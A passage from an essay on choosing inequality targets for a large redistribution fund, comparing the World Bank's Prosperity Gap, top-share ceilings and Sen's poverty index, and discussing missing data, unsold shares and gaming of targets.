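The measure responds both to growth and to how it is divided. It equals *z*/*m*, where *m* is mean income, multiplied by the average of *m*/*x*ᵢ, which is a relative measure of inequality. For the three people, the full measure starts at 3.8. Proportional growth raises mean income but leaves inequality unchanged, and it cuts the measure to 0.38. Growth that favours the poor cuts it to 0.13, and the equal dividend cuts it to 0.03, because both also reduce inequality.

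According to Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, the Bank wanted a new measure because hardly anyone outside universities uses the existing ones, though economists have had good measures of this kind for half a century. A search of development banks' documents found average income in 15,492 of them and the Atkinson index in 122. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) notes that few people could judge whether a 5% rise in such an index is alarming or trivial.

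Kraay and colleagues therefore defined what makes a measure simple. The world's figure should be the population-weighted average of its countries' figures. The result should be an amount of money or a ratio of two incomes, and the formula should contain at most one income chosen in advance, such as *z*. They proved that the Prosperity Gap is the only measure with these features that also improves whenever a richer person gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two.

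The proof gives the Prosperity Gap a built-in inequality aversion of 2, the same as Sterck's measure of poverty. Oddly, the Prosperity Gap's value follows from the requirements of simplicity and has no moral argument behind it. Kraay and colleagues answer that 2 is plausible anyway. One study of many countries found an average aversion of 1.92, and Sterck's surveys found slightly more than 2. But estimates based on what people buy lie between 0.6 and 1.6. Choosing a different standard *z* would rescale every figure but leave the rankings unchanged.

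The Prosperity Gap has much to recommend it as a target for a windfall fund. If transfers cost nothing to make, minimizing the gap means raising the lowest incomes first, but the measure also gives some weight to people above the line. The equal payment of $122 would lower the figure for someone on $2 a day from 14 to 12, and for someone on $100 a day by about 0.001.

The Prosperity Gap's weakness is that it gives little weight to incomes at the top. People above the standard made up 20% of the world's population in 2024 but contributed 2% of the total gap, according to the World Bank's *Global Prosperity Gap*. In the three-person example, changing the incomes to $2,300, $10,000 and $1,097,700 cuts the gap from 3.8 to 1.8. A fund told to halve the gap would have met its target even though the richest person held 99% of all income.

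Very low incomes have the reverse problem. Someone recorded as living on 10 cents a day counts as 280, as much as 62 people at the world average, and a recorded income that low is often a mistake. The fund would need a rule for these cases before it started.

### Missing data, unsold shares and gaming

Each of these targets can be used only where the data exist. Growth rates for the bottom 40% require two comparable surveys, and the World Bank's last edition had them for only 26 of 80 poorer countries. The Prosperity Gap needs one survey. Wealth data are even scarcer, and UNU-WIDER notes that many countries have little information on how wealth is distributed.

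Missing data on top incomes makes inequality look lower than it is. Suppose the top 1% receive 25% of a country's income but surveys miss half of that. Their recorded share is 12.5 out of 87.5, or about 14%, so a 20% ceiling on their share would appear to be met.

AI fortunes are especially easy to miss because they consist largely of shares. If a founder's shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion and she sells none of them, most income statistics record no gain. Suppose growth favours the poor in the example, but the richest person's extra 780 thousand dollars is a rise in the price of shares they keep. The recorded incomes are then 30, 200 and 100 thousand dollars, which give a Gini of 0.34 instead of the true 0.51. Counting unsold gains would fix this, but a stock market crash would then bring the fund closer to its target without helping anyone. Averaging over several years would reduce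 these swings.

People also respond to the rules. If payments depended on reported income, families would have a reason to report less, so Sahoo and colleagues used only characteristics that officials can verify. This problem may be smaller than it sounds, because a study they cite found little sign that families in Indonesia changed what they bought to qualify. Rich people have more ways to respond. An owner can leave profits inside a company, divide shares among relatives or move abroad, which lowers the recorded top share even though the family still controls the same capital.

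The fund's managers can game a target too. Under target 10.1, for example, they can help people near the fortieth percentile and neglect those at the bottom.

### Combining a minimum, priority and a ceiling

Each target misses something, so a fund could combine them. A minimum would protect the poorest, a priority formula would cover everyone above the minimum, and a ceiling on the top share would guard against concentrated power. The World Bank already uses more than one measure, tracking the Prosperity Gap alongside the number of countries with a Gini above 40.

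The objection is that a combined measure hides how much each part counts. Bourguignon and Fields illustrate this with Amartya Sen's poverty index, which combines the headcount, the average shortfall and the Gini among the poor, and produces results that few people who approved the formula would have predicted. Suppose the poverty line is $20 and there are ten poor people, of whom one has 10 cents, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. There is $10.10 to spend. Giving it all to the poorest produces an index of 0.0494, and giving it all to the richest of the poor produces 0.0493, so opposite policies score almost the same. The index is lowest when 10 cents goes to the person with $19.90 and the rest goes to the poorest. With other incomes, one of the two extremes produces the lowest index.

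A ceiling also has a hidden weight. If top shares may not exceed 80%, growth that favours the poor passes, with a top share of 79%. Faster growth that gave the three people $40,000, $220,000 and $1.2 million would fail, at 82%, even though all of them would be richer. The ceiling therefore puts more weight on three percentage points of top share than on another $10,000 a year for the poorest person. Someone worried about political power might accept that trade-off, but the people who set the ceiling should be aware of it.

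The managers of a fund with one budget have to choose when measures of inequality conflict, and their choices imply weights, even if nobody has written them down. This is still true if the fund keeps the measures separate, as UNU-WIDER recommends for studying inequality. It is better to rank the measures and state how much of a loss on one is acceptable for a given gain on another.

The fund probably shouldn't be responsible for the ceiling. The top 10% receive about 53% of the world's income, and if the whole trillion dollars came from them and went to everyone else, their share would only fall to about 52%. Taxes, ownership rules and limits on political donations can do more about the top than a fund's payments can, so the governments that control them should be responsible instead.

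That leaves the fund with a minimum that applies in every country, followed by a priority formula such as the Prosperity Gap. The minimum's priority still needs a limit, for the reasons that count against Crisp's absolute rule, and the formula can supply one. With an aversion of 2, a dollar for someone on $2 a day counts nine times as much as a dollar for someone on $6. The fund should then spend up to $9 to get one dollar to the poorer person, assuming the money that misses its target does no good. The average cost of $4 is well within that limit, but the country where the cost is $14.70 would need a cheaper method. With an aversion of 1, the limit would be $3, and even the average programme would be too expensive.
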